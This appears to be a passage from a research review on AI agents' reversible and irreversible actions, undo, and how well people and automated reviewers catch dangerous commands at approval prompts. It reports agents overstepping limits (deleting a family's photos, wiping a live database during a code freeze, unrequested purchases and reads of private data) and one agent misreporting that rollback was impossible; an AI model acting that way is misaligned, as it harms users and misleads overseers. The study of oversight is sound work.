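The command worked after an ordinary commit. But when the commit completed a merge, which combines two branches, the command restored the files and the branch without restoring Git's information about the merge. Git would then save the next commit as ordinary work, with no record that the branches had been combined. The files would look right, so a user who checked only those would think the recovery had succeeded.

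The same command also failed the fourth condition, because `HEAD~1` means the version before the latest one, no matter who made the latest. When a colleague had added a commit after the agent's, the command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file remained on the disk.

A similar problem arose in a test with SQLite. If an agent creates a table by mistake, deleting the table normally undoes it. In this test, somebody had since added a record to the table, and deleting the table destroyed the record too. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a simple comparison would have shown a perfect recovery.

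The basic definition of a reversible action doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes the undo comes straight after the action. The researchers' test software made recovery safer by first checking for later changes. With text files, it could remove the agent's edit and keep a colleague's later edit to a different paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. Rolling back a trial run before its changes become permanent avoids much of this problem, because nobody has had a chance to build on those changes.

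The tests also confirmed some of the register's more cautious labels. Creating one kind of SQLite table left a small internal table behind after the undo, so the action was compensable but not exactly reversible. A query that changed records took effect permanently before the tool reported back, so the database's cancel command, ROLLBACK, could not undo the changes.

All these experiments used small artificial files and databases, chosen to test particular claims. They show that a plausible undo can fail, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. They also involved no users, so although they establish what a user would have to know, they don't measure what users believe.

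### What people believe about undoing

Even trained people often disagree about whether an action is reversible. Zhang and colleagues began with three categories of reversibility but needed five after workshops with 12 experts. A user might be able to undo an action in one step, in several steps, only within a time limit, only at certain stages or only with outside help. For instance, a customer can easily cancel an order before it ships, but has to return the goods afterwards.

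The researchers then trained 16 people to classify actions from sequences of phone screens. The first two people to judge an action chose the same category of reversibility only 55.5% of the time. They agreed 95.0% of the time on its overall impact, which they rated by whether they would let an agent do it alone, want to confirm it first or insist on doing it themselves. People may find it easier to agree on when an agent should ask than on which actions can be undone.

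The comparison is rough because reversibility had more categories, and some disagreements may only have been about whether an undo took one step or several. The study also didn't test the annotators' answers by trying to undo the actions, so their level of agreement doesn't show how accurate they were.

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), a study at Virginia Tech, looked at how people react to an agent's actions rather than how they classify them. Twenty computer science undergraduates, most with little experience of agents, used an agent called OpenClaw for five tasks that varied in privacy, stakes and reversibility. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

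Students trusted OpenClaw less with emailing a professor (an average of 3.10) than with the other tasks (3.80 to 3.95), and they more strongly wanted it to get approval first (4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85). In their comments, all 20 students objected that OpenClaw had sent the email without checking with them. One acknowledged having told it to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text.

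The students reacted differently to the task with the highest stakes, in which OpenClaw identified the final version of an assignment and checked that nothing was missing. The researchers had labelled both this task and the email irreversible, but the students' wish for approval was only 2.40 for the assignment. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that irreversibility combined with visibility to other people probably explains the reaction to the email, and that high stakes alone don't.

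The label on the assignment task is questionable, however. Submitting the wrong file might be irreversible, but OpenClaw only recommended a file, and the student could check it before submitting. The students may have been distinguishing an agent that advises from one that acts. Irreversibility also did not explain all their discomfort. When OpenClaw planned a schedule, eight students were surprised that it had also written a file to their folder, which they could easily have deleted.

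Every student did the tasks in the same order, and this version of OpenClaw sent emails without showing them to the student first, so the ratings partly reflect that design. More importantly, the researchers assigned the reversibility labels themselves and never asked the students which actions they thought they could undo. A student might have wanted to see the email first because it could be retracted only briefly, because a professor would read it, or because they wanted to change the wording.

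There is therefore very little direct evidence. One study measured whether people agree about reversibility and the other measured when they want an agent to ask, but neither checked whether users who believed they could undo something actually could.

### Could undo buttons create false confidence?

People learn about undo from programs in which it usually works. In a word processor, undo reverses a change in the program's own memory. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Task-State Governance* that actions spanning several applications can have lasting outside effects that restoring a program's state doesn't remove. A user who expects an agent's actions to behave like edits in a document might approve them too readily, assuming that any mistake will be easy to undo.

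An agent could make this error more likely in two ways. It may use an unfamiliar method to get a familiar result, such as deleting a file with `rm` instead of moving it to the Trash. Railway's customers had the same problem when the grace period they knew from the dashboard didn't apply to the API. An agent may also act while the user is doing something else. Having two minutes to retract a message is much less useful to someone who approved ten messages and went to lunch than to someone who has just pressed "send".

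A safety net may make people bolder, as ShellVis seemed to do for two of the programmers who tried it. That boldness is sensible when the safety net works, but none of these studies tested whether a familiar undo button leads people to approve actions they can't undo. The students' reaction to the email suggests that people aren't equally confident about everything an agent does, although it doesn't show whether they thought the email could be retracted.

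### Interfaces that mark what cannot be restored

An interface could reduce false confidence by showing the limits of undo before the user relies on it. Yang and colleagues built one called TaskVM, which displays what the user wants to change, what must stay the same and what the applications currently show. It marks each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible. If the user asks to go back, TaskVM previews which steps it can restore and which effects will remain, and it locks the irreversible steps so that users don't think it can undo them.

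Yang and colleagues tested TaskVM on 37 people, who also used an ordinary chat interface for comparison. Both interfaces replayed recorded work by an agent, so the agent behaved the same way in both. Participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat, and their trust at 5.54 with TaskVM and 4.36 with chat. Eleven people made a total of 17 rollback requests with TaskVM, mostly without a prompt from the task, while two people made a total of four with chat.

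When participants intervened, however, they were equally successful with both interfaces. With each, 12 of 35 attempts were correct at the moment of intervention, and 18 of 35 were correct by the end of the task. Yang and colleagues treat this as a check that neither interface offered easier opportunities to intervene, not as a comparison of how well the two would work with a live agent. Even so, participants felt more in control without any measured improvement in their results.

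Another result is weak evidence that this was not false confidence. Participants said how confident they were, then answered questions about what the agent had changed and what was protected. Average confidence was about 70% with both interfaces, but 12 of 21 sets of answers were entirely correct with TaskVM, compared with 9 of 20 with chat. Only eight people answered with both interfaces, too few to establish a real difference.

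The study came close to testing perceived reversibility directly. In one task, the experimenter asked participants to undo a chat message they had sent, and the interface had to make clear that this was impossible. But Yang and colleagues give no separate result for whether participants could tell what was reversible, and TaskVM differed from chat in so many ways that we can't tell from its overall ratings what the marks contributed.

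Rollback was also unreliable in a separate automated test with a live model. TaskVM restored the protected information in four of six attempts, while two agents without a restore function never did. A user who relied on a "reversible" label would have been misled in the other two attempts.

Agents could instead judge reversibility themselves and ask users only when it matters. In Pochampally's tests, all ten models chose to act without asking less often when an action was irreversible, by 17 to 63 percentage points. But many of the paired reversible and irreversible scenarios also differed in other ways. Every model also asked less often when carrying out a task than when only judging a proposed action.

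Designers would also have to agree on what the marks mean, and they disagree even about how to classify a sent message. Zhai and colleagues call an email compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible. Yang and colleagues give a cancellation message as an example of compensation, yet treat the sent message in their experiment as irreversible.

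Whether a sent message can be undone depends on what it says. A follow-up can correct a wrong meeting time, but it can't make the recipient forget a colleague's salary. A fixed label on the "send" action can't reflect this difference, but a user who reads the message before approving it may notice it immediately.

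## How often do professional users stop a dangerous command?

The approval prompt is a user's last chance to prevent an action that nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test of whether people stop such actions at the prompt. In August the company announced that an automated reviewer would take over most approvals for many users of its programming agent, and it published the experiment to support the change.

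A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no damage.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command (13.6%). Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The human figure has a margin of error of only about two percentage points, so the doubts about it concern what it measures.

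### What a human would have added

Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both a human and the automated reviewer, they would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the automated reviewer alone. The catch rate would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%, and 110 dangerous commands would still have got through.

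The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the reviewer allowed. Although they rarely refused commands, they would have refused about 16 of these if their refusals had been unrelated to the reviewer's. The testers and the reviewer tended to miss the same commands, much as people who inspect the same spreadsheet tend to miss the same errors. Perhaps these commands looked less alarming.

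The result might be worse if users could overrule the reviewer. After a block, Claude Code sometimes asks the user for permission to go ahead. If users answered as the testers did, they would let through 800 of the 937 blocked commands. They might consider a rare question about a blocked action more carefully than a routine prompt, but the experiment did not test this.

A more careful person could add many more than six catches. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, the reviewer missed 17%. Anthropic said at the time that for someone who checks every action carefully, switching to the reviewer is "arguably a regression".

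### Did the testers fail to look or fail to understand?

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Habituation would produce this decline, but it explains only part of the approvals. If all the testers had refused at the early rate, about 179 would have stopped the command instead of 143, and about 874 would still have approved it.

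Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster and less careful from the start. Unless the dangerous prompt came at a random point in each session, the figures mix changes in each tester's behavior over time with differences between testers.

The experiment is even weaker evidence about comprehension, because nobody measured it. Some testers may have approved the command without reading it or because they misread it. Others may have understood it and let it run because the project belonged to the study and nothing in it mattered, which may have been a reasonable choice.

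Anthropic also doesn't report how often testers refused safe commands. Someone who refused one prompt in seven at random would stop about 14% of dangerous commands without being able to tell them from safe ones. Claude Code users refuse only about 3% of prompts in ordinary work, which suggests that the testers did better than chance, but the testers were different people in a different setting.

The article doesn't include any of the commands, which makes the low rate hard to interpret. If the "clearly dangerous" commands openly deleted a user's home folder, most professionals who read the prompt would presumably have recognised the danger, and the low rate would suggest inattention or indifference. But a command that used an unfamiliar option of an obscure program could be clearly dangerous to the person who designed the test and mean nothing to the tester.

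Anthropic sells Claude Code, and the result favours the change it was announcing. An outside vendor recorded the approvals, which adds some credibility, but no independent group has repeated the experiment. Commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. He points out that the reviewer still misses 11% of the commands, and he wants independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about defending agents against malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

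### Habituation in people who knew what to refuse

An older experiment on phone apps comes closer to separating users who don't pay attention from users who don't understand. To make sure participants knew which requests were dangerous, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, told students never to install an app that asked for any of four permissions, such as deleting photos or charging purchases to a credit card. Each student had to pass a short quiz on the rule before starting.

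The students then installed and ranked three apps on their own phones each weekday for three weeks. They believed the app store was unrelated to the researchers, who had built it. The analysis covered 102 students, who saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average.

Among students whose warnings always looked the same, refusals of forbidden apps fell from 87% to 55%. Among those whose warnings changed each time, with different colours, symbols or animations, refusals fell only to 76%. The students still thought the forbidden permissions were dangerous. When asked afterwards how much each permission concerned them, they rated the forbidden ones 6.03 out of 7 on average and the harmless ones 1.97.

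Repeated warnings can therefore become much less effective even when people understand the request and see only a few warnings a day. In a companion experiment with brain scans and eye tracking, attention to warnings fell over five days and recovered only partly overnight.

The students still began at 87%, compared with about 17% for Anthropic's testers. Comprehension could explain part of this gap, since the students had a rule in plain words and the testers had to recognise a dangerous command themselves. But the students were also protecting their own phones and could lose course credit for reviewing too many forbidden apps.

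The testers may also have been habituated to prompts before the study began. Vance and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment in which 81% of participants ignored a download warning, and 56% of those blamed their daily exposure to warnings in general. A professional who had approved thousands of prompts at work would already be less attentive to them, so the 17% figure may not show how people respond to prompts they haven't yet learned to ignore.

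Another experiment in their review resembles Anthropic's. Participants saw the same dialog message many times in quick succession, and when its contents changed, only 14% noticed immediately. The similarity to the 13.6% figure is a coincidence, but the experiment shows that a rate this low can occur without anyone misunderstanding a command.

### Approval rates in ordinary use

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from the 93% Anthropic reported in March. They reject 39% of the plans in which Claude describes what it intends to do. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

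That may be true, but there are other explanations. Plans are written in ordinary language, so users may find them easier to judge. There are also fewer plans than commands. Rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for a different approach, even when the plan isn't dangerous. Once a user has agreed to a plan, there should be less to reject in the commands that carry it out.

Most commands are also harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 commands are dangerous. A user who refuses those 10 and another 20 unwanted commands approves 97%. A user who refuses 30 at random also approves 97%, but will usually stop none of the dangerous ones.

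OpenAI's automated reviewer for its programming agent Codex shows that a high approval rate is compatible with careful review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives, yet refused 90.3% of artificial test cases in which an agent went too far. The paper also says that lack of expertise, fatigue or both lead human users to approve commands they don't fully understand, but it does not measure how much each contributes.

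The 97% leaves out actions for which users have stopped Claude Code from asking. As of June 2026, 49.5% of its active command-line users had written at least one standing rule that allows certain shell commands. Many had a rule like this one:

`Bash(python:*)`

The rule allows any command that starts Python, a programming language. This permits almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere. A quarter of interactive sessions start with all permission prompts switched off.

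Some users who switch off approval prompts still supervise the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. But the experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic believes that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. This can work for a long editing job, but it would not have helped PocketOS, whose database disappeared in nine seconds.

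### Harm despite approval

Anthropic also compared harm in real work under manual approval and under the automated reviewer. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database. Actions that the user had not explicitly requested caused serious harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer.

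These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates among all sessions could be very different. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. If the safety software flags a session because the reviewer blocked something in it, the automated group would contain extra sessions in which no harm occurred. The comparison shows that manual approval fails to prevent some serious harm, but not how much of the difference is due to the people approving.

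*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of these. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt had not shown what the command would do to the user's files. These add up to 111, so six reports involved both problems.

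One of their examples concerns a harmless request to replace the word "hello" in a file called foo. The part of Codex's command that did the work was this:

`sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo`

In this command, `sed` is a text-editing program, `-i` makes it change the file itself, and the two dots mean the file is in the folder above the current one. Codex put the edit between a check that the file existed and a search to display the result, so the user had to find it in a long line of code. The prompt also offered to stop asking about `sed -i`. A user who wanted one word changed could easily accept, which would let Codex later edit other files without asking.

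In these reports, users more often failed to check a command than checked it and missed the danger. The counts do not show how common each problem is in general, because people choose which accidents to report. One problem can also lead to the other. Zhong and colleagues argue that frequent prompts with little useful information drive users to approve everything, and a user who stopped checking for that reason would be counted only among the 80 who did not check.

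### What practitioners say about their own approvals

Surveys can measure users' understanding only as users themselves report it. In a survey of 115 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents do. Of the 107 who went on to the questions about permissions, only 47.7% said they read requests carefully. At least 25 of those 107 claimed full understanding but did not say they read requests carefully, even if all eight who dropped out had claimed full understanding.

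The two answers are consistent because the first concerns agents in general, and people can learn what an agent did from its results. Of the 115 users, 73.9% review the agent's changes by hand. This gives them a good understanding of finished work, but to approve a command, they have to predict what it will do.

Interviewees gave more modest answers than survey respondents. Almost half of the 18 interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent, and several distinguished what they could see from what happened "under the hood". One had approved an action and then watched the agent do something they hadn't expected. The two groups may have differed, or the interviews may have given people more chance to think of exceptions.

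A larger survey suggests that being careful with code doesn't make people careful with actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could be due to chance. In code review, developers examine a finished change that they can return to later, whereas an approval prompt interrupts other work and concerns an action that hasn't happened yet.

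Among developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents, which might affect both how many problems they hear of and how quickly they approve actions. The researchers note that a quick approval can be sensible when an action is familiar and harmless.

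Half of the developers agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Some of Anthropic's testers may likewise have approved the dangerous command knowing they didn't understand it, rather than because they were inattentive or thought they understood it.

### Cues in place of a full assessment

Practitioners usually look for signs that a command deserves attention rather than working out everything it will do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 31.8% of respondents check which file a request names and 25.2% concentrate on the command or title. When a request would write, delete or gain extra privileges, 76.6% look more closely, and 63.6% do so when a request is unexpected.

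These cues work well when the danger is visible, as with "volumeDelete" in the PocketOS request. They help less with `sort names.txt > names.txt` or `make clean`, which can destroy files even though neither contains a word like "delete". An unexpected request is a useful warning that the agent is overreaching, if the user still remembers what they asked for.

Other cues make practitioners more willing to approve an action, including a controlled or isolated environment (82.2%) and trust in the tool or its maker (57.0%). Isolation limits damage, but an isolated agent with internet access can still send files out. A user who trusts an agent because of its earlier commands still knows little about the next one, and Anthropic used this in its experiment by changing a single prompt in a series. The testers also knew they were in a test environment, which gave anyone who relied on isolation a reason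 to approve.

Some practitioners avoid judging the most worrying requests by refusing them. More than half (56.1%) say they would never grant an agent administrator rights, and 23.4% would never let it delete anything. One interviewee's rule was "You cannot sudo anything" (sudo runs a command with administrator rights). A user can follow this rule without understanding the rest of the command. But it also blocks harmless software updates, and it doesn't stop dangerous commands that need no special rights, such as one that deletes the user's own documents.

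## What do people without software training approve?

A professional who approves a dangerous command may not have known what it would do. Yan's August 2026 experiment, in which US residents from outside the software industry supervised an agent, removed most of that difficulty. Its prompts described actions in plain words, such as "Read your private messages", and gave the recipient, the amount or the data involved. Technical language therefore can't explain any approvals of actions that participants had never asked for.

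The simulated day had 18 actions. Eleven served its stated goals, such as booking a ride to the airport, and seven were overreach. The analysis covered 113 people in three groups:

- 34 people allowed or denied every action.
- 44 people shared the work with an automated reviewer, which let eight actions run and passed the other ten to the user.
- 35 people first set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and reading private information. A rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

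| Group | Overreach blocked | Required actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Approved each action | 142 of 238 (60%) | 94.1% |
| Automated reviewer | 166 of 308 (54%) | 96.9% |
| Standing rules | 97 of 245 (40%) | At most 97.1% |

The last figure is an upper bound. Yan describes completion in the rules group as high, and "never" rules alone blocked 11 of the group's 385 required actions.

People in the first group were more likely to approve required actions (94%) than overreach (40%), so they were not clicking at random, but they still approved 96 of the 238 overreach requests. They spent about eight seconds on each decision, long enough to read one short line. They also refused far more often than the professional testers who saw a dangerous command, though the two experiments differ too much for a fair comparison.

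The test with professionals left open whether people take more care when software has already singled out an action, and the second group's result bears on that question. The automated reviewer passed all seven overreach actions to the user, and participants knew that the assistant would ask only about actions it was unsure of. They still approved 142 of the 308 requests (46%), which is no better than the people who had to judge every action.

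### Were the approved extras mistakes?

Approval varied widely between actions. The last column covers only people in the rules group whose rule for that kind of action was "ask", because the others in that group didn't see the prompt.

| Overreach action | Approved each action | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
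| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |

The airport call is an outlier that accounts for 30 of the first group's 96 approvals. Without it, that group approved 66 of 204 requests, or about a third.

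As with the call, people may simply have liked some of the other extras, and the instructions left room for that. Participants were told that there were no right or wrong answers and that the job was like "supervising a new assistant", and a good supervisor sometimes accepts an assistant's suggestion.

There is some evidence against reading these approvals as a sign that the actions were welcome. Before the day began, everyone answered eight questions about similar actions, such as whether the assistant should permanently delete an old record that they had not asked it to touch. In the rules group, 56 of the later prompts were for an overreach action of a kind that the same person had said "never" to a few minutes earlier. People approved 24 of these (43%), and 17 of the 35 people did so at least once.

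It is possible, though, because a $12 price may look more reasonable than "an optional add-on" did. Each question also asked whether the assistant should act "on its own", so some people who answered "never" may have meant only that it should check with them first, although the page defined "never" as a block.

In a better test at the end of the experiment, participants saw a list of the actions that had run and marked each one as fine, unwanted or unsure. Yan does not report their answers. The 40% measures only how often people let the agent go beyond its task, and the share of real mistakes is probably lower.

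### Rules that send the decision back

Most participants did not use standing rules to decide in advance what an agent could do. Such rules are supposed to help because people can make these decisions calmly, before an agent asks them in the middle of a task. Of the 140 rules participants set, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four kinds of action.

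An "ask" rule leaves the decision until the agent proposes an action. In this group, participants' rules led to prompts for 199 overreach actions, and participants approved 133 of them (66.8%). Another 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules, so participants had explicitly approved about nine in ten of the 148 overreach actions that ran.

Both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped them without hindering the task. Ten people chose "never", while 23 chose "ask", and most of those 23 then let the agent read their bank transactions and messages. They could not have known beforehand that the task could be done without this access. In the other three categories, firm rules did hinder the task, and the group blocked 11 required actions as a result.

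The 66.8% is high partly because people with firm objections could choose "never" and drop out of the count, leaving the more willing to answer. But this doesn't explain the whole gap. Of all the overreach actions in the group, including those that "never" rules stopped, 60% ran, compared with 40% among people who judged each action. Yan's adjusted estimate of the difference is 20.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 8.1 to 32.1. The gap between the rules group and the automated-reviewer group was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

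After the first 100 submissions, Yan assigned all new participants to the rules group, so 19 of its 35 members were not randomly assigned. This matters less than it might because the difference is in the same direction among the earlier recruits alone, where the rules group blocked 25.0 points less overreach than the first group. However, that estimate rests on only 16 people with rules.

The rules did not clearly save time either. They cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people needed about half a minute to set them, so the total time was 129 seconds with the rules and 142 without. The saving should grow over weeks of use, since people set the rules only once.

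The popularity of "ask" fits what people say they want. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults about 45 tasks an agent might take over. In written answers, respondents often favoured letting the AI do much of the work while they kept some involvement or the final say. "Ask" gives people the final say, but they may not use it to refuse.

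### Feeling in control

Participants in all three of Yan's groups said they felt highly in control and clearly understood what each decision allowed. The rules group's ratings did not differ reliably from the others' on either measure. People whose agent carried out 60% of its overreaching actions felt about as much in control as people whose agent carried out 40%.

They were right to feel in control if they welcomed the extras, but they might not have known if their attention had slipped. *Looks Fine to Me* reports a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday use of AI, in which people could describe having relaxed their oversight but may not have noticed it while it was happening. Either way, a high rating for control is poor evidence that a permission system protects anyone.

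The participants were in a simulation that lasted about 11 minutes. The bank account and timesheet weren't real, so approving an action had no real consequences for them. They might have refused more with their own money and messages at stake. On the other hand, more than a third of the actions were overreach, presumably far more than on an ordinary day, and people may be less alert to overreach when it occurs in only one request in a hundred. The simulated day also consisted largely of travel and messages, and Wheeler and colleagues found people more willing to delegate travel and communication than health or professional tasks.

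### Approving messages that reveal too much

An earlier experiment deals better with the objection about welcome extras, because it judged people by their own standards. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, gave each of 300 US participants one of six situations, such as answering a mother who asks how work is going. The experiment had three steps:

1. The participant wrote a reply.
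2. The participant read a reply by an AI agent and chose their own, the agent's or "both look good". The agent's reply contained sensitive details, in this case confidential information from work.
3. The researchers pointed out the sensitive details and asked how harmful it would be to reveal them.

Almost half of the participants (48.0%) preferred the agent's reply to their own or liked both. By their own later ratings, the rate of harmful disclosure was 15.7% in the replies they wrote. The rate would be 38.4% if they sent the agent's reply only when they preferred it, and 55.0% if they also sent it when they liked both.

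Participants could read the sensitive details, which were on the screen in ordinary English, but most judged the reply on other things, such as whether it sounded personal or had catchy wording. Only 28.3% chose their own, less revealing draft and mentioned privacy as a reason.

These figures probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. The researchers picked agent replies that contained every sensitive detail, and the models that wrote them are now old. People may also rate a disclosure as more harmful once somebody has labelled it "confidential strategy". Participants chose the better of two drafts, whereas a user approving an email decides whether to send one. But approval prompts for emails have the same weakness, since a user who checks whether a message reads well can easily miss what it gives away.

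Ordinary users also misjudge which data an agent needs. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant by choosing what it could share in a range of situations. Participants often gave it too much access or too little. Their choices were fairly consistent, however, and a model that learned from a person's earlier decisions and those of similar users predicted new ones with 85.1% accuracy. Such a model could spare people many prompts, but if someone had been sharing too much, it would learn to do the same for them.

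Supervising an agent sometimes makes people more careful. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched agents operate websites with dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising an agent. They often avoided them by ending the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected. This requires no technical knowledge, but people do have to notice the unexpected action, and eight participants described switching back and forth between the agent's written plan and its live actions, often missing some of what it did.

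Stopping at the first surprise would also have worked on Yan's simulated day, where all seven extras departed from the task. Perhaps people didn't think to stop because the extras looked like favours.

### Building software without reading the code

Some people without software training now approve whole programs, not just single actions. In vibe coding, a person describes a program to an AI, runs the code it writes and asks for changes until the program seems to work. They accept hundreds of lines of code based on how the program behaves.

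*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who work this way, divided equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups said that AI-written code is often flawed, and they did not differ reliably in how much they trusted code they didn't fully understand.

About 45% of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, while some non-developers, but nobody in the other groups, said they never do. Non-developers were also more likely than professionals to respond to an error by prompting the AI again instead of debugging, and more likely to give up because they couldn't understand the code. Practice seems to matter more than job title, since the three groups no longer differed reliably once Fawzy and colleagues accounted for how people used AI and how much they coded without it. Of the non-developers,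 46.3% never code without AI, so they get little of that practice.

*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) mentions a non-professional in another study who pasted 31 error messages in a row back to the AI. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 blog posts, forum threads and similar sources, uses the term "vulnerable developers" for people who can build software but cannot debug it.

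Unlike an error message, a security fault usually gives the user no sign that something is wrong, because the program still works. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, examined 200 publicly available applications that AI agents had written almost entirely. They found at least one security weakness in 91.0% of them, and rated about two thirds of the 1,186 weaknesses as high or critical. One application, for a healthcare provider, exposed a large volume of customer information. Its owner could have clicked through every page without noticing a problem. The 91.0% is not an error rate for people without training, because the applications were not selected by their builders' skill. Some of the builders may have been professionals who chose not to look.

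### A deletion approved in plain words

Reports of lost files often leave out what the user saw before approving the agent's action, but Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, has given at least the gist of what he saw. He asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked permission to delete what it had identified as "temporary Microsoft Office files", and Davidov agreed. A folder with 15 years of family photos disappeared.

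NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the agent deleted more than 15,000 photos through the terminal, so they were not in the Trash. Davidov got them back after Apple's support staff told him how to restore an earlier state of his iCloud storage.

If his account is accurate, Davidov understood the request. Temporary files are meant to be disposable, and most people would have approved the request. But the description did not match what the agent deleted. The prompt's plain wording made it easy to read, but to check whether it was true, he would have needed the names of the files, or at least of the folder.

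It isn't certain that Davidov approved the command that deleted the photos. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* quotes the agent's explanation that, while reorganising the photos, its script ran `rm -rf` on what it took to be a separate, empty folder. That doesn't sound like the removal of temporary Office files, which is what Davidov remembers approving. One script may have done both jobs, or he may have approved one deletion and lost the photos to another. The agent gave its explanation after the event, the wording of the prompt comes from Davidov's memory, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records the episode as an allegation.

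Davidov is also an imperfect example of an untrained user. Landymore calls him a developer. According to dev.ua, he had earlier told Business Insider that his fund had replaced its analysts with AI agents, so he was at least used to the idea of handing work to them.

*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports a better-known loss, in which an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. The user, Jason Lemkin, had not approved the deletion, so the case does not belong in this group. It is still relevant to people who depend on an agent's descriptions. ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse* reports that the agent then told Lemkin the database could not be rolled back to an earlier version, but the rollback worked when he tried it anyway.

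## What do paste-and-run scams show about how people read commands?

Davidov approved a deletion after reading a short description of it. Victims of a paste-and-run scam get a false description or none, and they run the command themselves. The scam, often called ClickFix, is a deception that gets people to paste and run a harmful command on their own computers. A typical case, as Microsoft describes it in a guide to the technique, goes like this:

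1. An email, an advertisement or a compromised website leads someone to a page with a false error message or a "prove you are human" box.
2. When the visitor clicks, the page puts a command on the clipboard.
3. The page presents a few more steps as part of the check or the repair: open a certain system window, paste, and press Enter.
4. The command fetches malicious software, often a program that steals information.

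The system window is usually the Run box, a Windows tool for starting programs by typing their names. Microsoft believes scammers choose it because most of their targets don't know what it is for. These people have no reason to think pressing Enter there differs from pressing Enter on a web page. Some commands also contain a phrase such as "I am not a robot", so a visitor who glances at the pasted text may see the words they expected.

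Microsoft's examples of these scams use ordinary pretexts, including a Word document that won't display, a notice about a US Social Security statement and a free film that starts with a check that the visitor is human. In each case, pasting the command looks like a small chore the visitor must do to get something they want.

### How common is the scam?

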